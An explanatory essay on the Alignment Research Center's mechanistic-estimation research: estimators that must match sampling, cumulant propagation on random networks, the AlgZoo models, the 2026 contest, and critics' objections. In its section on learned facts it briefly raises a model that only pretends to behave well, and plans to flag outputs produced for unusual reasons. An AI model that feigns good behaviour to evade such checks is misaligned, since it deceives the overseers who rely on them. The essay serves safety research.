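Here E_c and E_x are averages over random values of c and x, and Var_x is the variance as x changes. The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate made from 1/ε² random samples. For example, if a network is right 90 per cent of the time and ε is 0.01, sampling uses 10,000 inputs and is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. G has to be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time.

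The input has two parts to keep G from copying its answer from the explanation. If the input were only x, the explanation could just be the correct average. With c included, G has to give a good answer for a typical value of c, and there are usually too many values for the explanation to list every answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, then run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because we haven't yet found anything in the network's structure that connects the other inputs to those 100. If the network does always return 1, the explanation must include the reason.

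ARC uses an example to explain why such an estimator should keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 inputs looks equally likely to return 0 or 1 but returns 1 only 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, which is too large to be chance, so something must cause it. Perhaps several gates share an input, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them.

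ARC expects that an estimator that can always match sampling will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. But if we know about the three conditions, about three million samples are enough for a rough estimate.

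ARC had also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is false, based on a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found. They did achieve the improvement in several cases, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling.

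### Explanations that nobody can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect people to understand its explanations of trained networks. An explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only the estimator has to use it. ARC's *AlgZoo* goes further and equates an explanation of a trained network with a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance.

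This would not be an explanation on most of the other views. Hamami and Morris require a person to reconstruct the plan of a proof. Giunchiglia and Walsh want a simpler theory, and a description as large as the network may not be simpler. Bundy would recognise the attempt to predict success from a reason, but he also wants plans that are short and cover many cases.

The work of Gross and colleagues comes closest to ARC's approach, since nobody reads most of a compact proof either. But a computer can check a compact proof, whereas ARC does not require its estimator to verify the explanation. For example, a training procedure might try many random networks and keep one that scores unusually well by luck. The explanation can include this fact, but there may be no short way to confirm it.

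An engineer could therefore use an explanation of this kind to predict how often a network will fail without understanding why it fails. The estimate would still be more than a test result, because it would follow from how the network works. Finding out if anyone can produce such an estimate seems more important than deciding whether it counts as an explanation.

### Networks with random weights

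*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that have not been trained. These are multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in each layer and weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output for one particular set of weights, when the inputs follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

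Their method is a refined version of cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how a set of quantities varies. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The variances are 1 and all the others are 0.
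2. Work out the cumulants after multiplying by the first layer's weights. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Estimate the cumulants after applying ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Keep only those up to a chosen order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then return the averages of the outputs.

A network with one input x shows what the different orders contribute. Let the first layer compute h = ReLU(x) and k = ReLU(−x), each with an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and let a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(h − k). If we treat h and k as independent, h − k has a variance of 0.682, and the estimate for the neuron's average is 0.329. But h and k are never both positive, so they have a covariance of −0.159. Including the covariance raises the variance of h − k to 1 and the estimate to 0.399, which is exact because h − k = x.

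The average output of a neuron that computes ReLU(h + k) is harder to estimate. The true average is 0.798, but the estimate from averages, variances and covariances is 0.824. The method assumes that h + k follows a bell curve, which includes negative values, though h + k is never negative. Adding the third-order cumulant brings the estimate down to 0.802.

In a wide random network, neurons are nearly independent. Their covariances are typically on the order of 1/√n for a network of width n, or about 1/16 when n is 256, so the cumulants that the method drops tend to be small. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach a given small error.

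They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using five random networks for each setting and about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. The best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times with four. With eight layers, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants were worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code.

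The result most useful for safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the final layer to output whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened. Estimating a probability below 1/N from N sampled inputs is less accurate than guessing zero. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their method had a typical error of under 30 per cent for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695.

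This is strong evidence that we can sometimes learn about rare behaviour without observing it. But assuming independence should work best for random weights, since no training has arranged them to do anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can become important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to keep. ARC hopes to supply this information as advice, updated at each step of training. It compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

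### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's estimates have done well on one kind of trained network, small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They come much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds Gross and colleagues proved. However, those bounds are easier to beat than sampling, because a few thousand random lists would also give an accuracy very close to the truth.

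*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, published as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each one.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
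|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99 per cent | Fully |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5 per cent | More or less fully |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3 per cent | Only in part |

ARC used its analysis to build a perfect version of the smallest network by hand. This network identifies the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. After it reads the first number, x₀, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After it reads the second, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only one of these can be positive, and it shows which number is smaller.

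The trained network does nearly the same. It is slightly wrong because two pairs of values that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs.

ARC also applied surprise accounting, its measure of how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. The total was about 40 bits, including 22 from the two near-equalities. Finding those weights in training probably took about that much optimization, so ARC considers the explanation complete.

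This analysis checked each region of inputs in which the network behaves like a simple linear formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the method is no use for the network with 432 weights. For that network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. One holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others hold the largest excluding some other number. These are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. For the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum is 9 if we leave out 3 or 5, but 5 if we leave out 9, so 5 is the second largest.

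Using this idea, ARC built a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained one. But ARC could describe only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons this way, and it could not turn the description into a good estimate of accuracy. By mathematicians' standards, ARC has explained how one could solve the problem, but not why the trained network solves it as often as it does.

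The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does, and says that success with most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) still described trained networks as difficult even when they are tiny.

### The 2026 contest

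That contest used random networks again. Contestants received the weights and had to estimate the average outputs within a fixed limit on computation. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to use sampling.

In the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions for the second phase closed in October.

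*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, shows that cumulant propagation performs badly in deep networks. At 32 layers, a simple version based on averages and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Higher orders did little to help. The gain from ARC's version with third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. One published entry combined the two approaches by sampling the network and using a mechanistic estimate of the values at the sixth layer to correct for unrepresentative samples, which cut the error by a factor of 2.39.

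The first phase doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is about what is possible, not what contestants found in a few weeks. The leading entrants published nothing, so the survey cannot show exactly how they got their results. But the result suggests that success with shallow networks was a poor predictor of success with deep ones, even when the networks are untrained. Neither phase tested trained networks, which are a harder problem.

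### Does every pattern have a reason?

ARC's programme depends on there being an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the name "no-coincidence principle" for the idea that a striking mathematical pattern has a reason. ARC's version is that every surprising statement has an explanation that, in the right language, is not much longer than the statement.

ARC has also proposed a computational version that is precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. For a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, the question is whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output, so we should expect about 1,000 cases, and finding none would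 be an astonishing coincidence.

The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with this property when given suitable advice of reasonable length, and that for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice would make it accept. The advice only has to identify a feature of the circuit that random circuits almost always lack, and need not prove that the circuit has the property. The conjecture therefore captures part of the difference between an explanation and a proof.

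David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts the general principle. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC would have to say that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. He accepts that the principle could still be true.

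### An estimate that missed the exceptions

Even when an explanation exists, people may overlook it for a long time. In the 1930s, Harald Cramér studied the primes by treating each large number x as if it were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. On this model, an interval of length (ln x)³ starting at x should contain about (ln x)² primes, and the percentage error should shrink towards zero as x grows. In 1943 Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this is true of almost all such intervals.

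In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that it is not true of all the intervals. However far we go, some contain too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others too few. The same is true if we replace the exponent 3 with any other number greater than 1.

The exceptions come from small primes. Of the ten numbers that follow a multiple of 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), only the first can be prime, because the other nine are all divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. In an average run of ten numbers, about 2.3 are divisible by none of these four primes. Maier used a similar construction with many more primes to produce intervals where divisibility rules out unusually many or unusually few numbers. The effect becomes smaller for longer intervals but does not vanish.

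Andrew Granville later proposed a corrected model that first removes the multiples of small primes and treats only the remaining numbers as random. It raises the predicted size of the largest gaps between primes near x from about (ln x)² to at least 1.12 times that.

This history partly supports ARC, because the exceptions had a reason and the estimate improved once people took it into account. However, mathematicians had always known about divisibility by small primes, yet they took about fifty years to notice its effect on these intervals. Checking random intervals would not have helped, since the estimate is right for almost all of them. An estimate of a network's behaviour could fail in the same way, by being accurate on average but wrong about the rare cases that matter most for safety.

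### Facts that a network has simply learned

Matolcsi's main objection is about what networks learn from data. The language model GPT-2 writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it has only learned that one word usually follows the other. The reason for this pattern lies outside the network, in history, so an explanation of GPT-2 should presumably treat the pattern as a basic fact. But if we may also treat "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a basic fact, we can't use the explanation to tell whether the model is only pretending.

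This line is hard to draw by asking for the deepest explanation available. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which plays no part in how the network works, and never reach the question of whether the network is deceptive. Matolcsi thinks the explanation should include only what the network itself "knows", but he doubts that anyone can make this precise.

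One researcher replied that training already solves a similar problem. It leads a network to memorise some facts and derive others without anyone specifying which, so a search for explanations run alongside training might do the same. Matolcsi answered that training only has to improve the network's performance. The search would also have to explain deception, even when doing so didn't improve performance, while ignoring countless other things that don't affect performance either.

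His other objections concern what ARC would do with the explanations. One plan is to raise an alarm whenever a network produces its usual output for an unusual reason. But this can also happen in harmless new situations, so there may be many false alarms. Another plan is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but the error in the estimate may be larger than the probability itself. If an estimate could be off by one in a million, we cannot use it to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero.

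Hilton agreed that these were serious problems, but replied that the best case for ARC's work did not depend on either plan, because a formal theory of heuristic arguments that applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of learned facts. He still expected the problem to become more concrete once researchers had a working notion of explanation, but thought ARC should give it some attention in the meantime.

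Winer (2026) points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that Matolcsi's criticism predates much of what ARC now considers central, including the matching sampling principle. ARC now hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a network, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the network to reduce that probability. This is a clearer plan, and the results on rare events in random networks partly answer the worry about small probabilities. But those results do not address Matolcsi's main objection, because a random network has not learned anything.

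Matolcsi left ARC because of his doubts, and puts the chance that its full plan will work at about zero. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, is more hopeful. He thinks everything a network does very likely has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding these explanations is feasible below 50%.

Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, handling networks trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling cannot. An estimate this low is compatible with most of Matolcsi's criticisms. Christiano defends ARC's work as a backup in case other ways of making AI safe fail. He also thinks that if the work is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve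 months.
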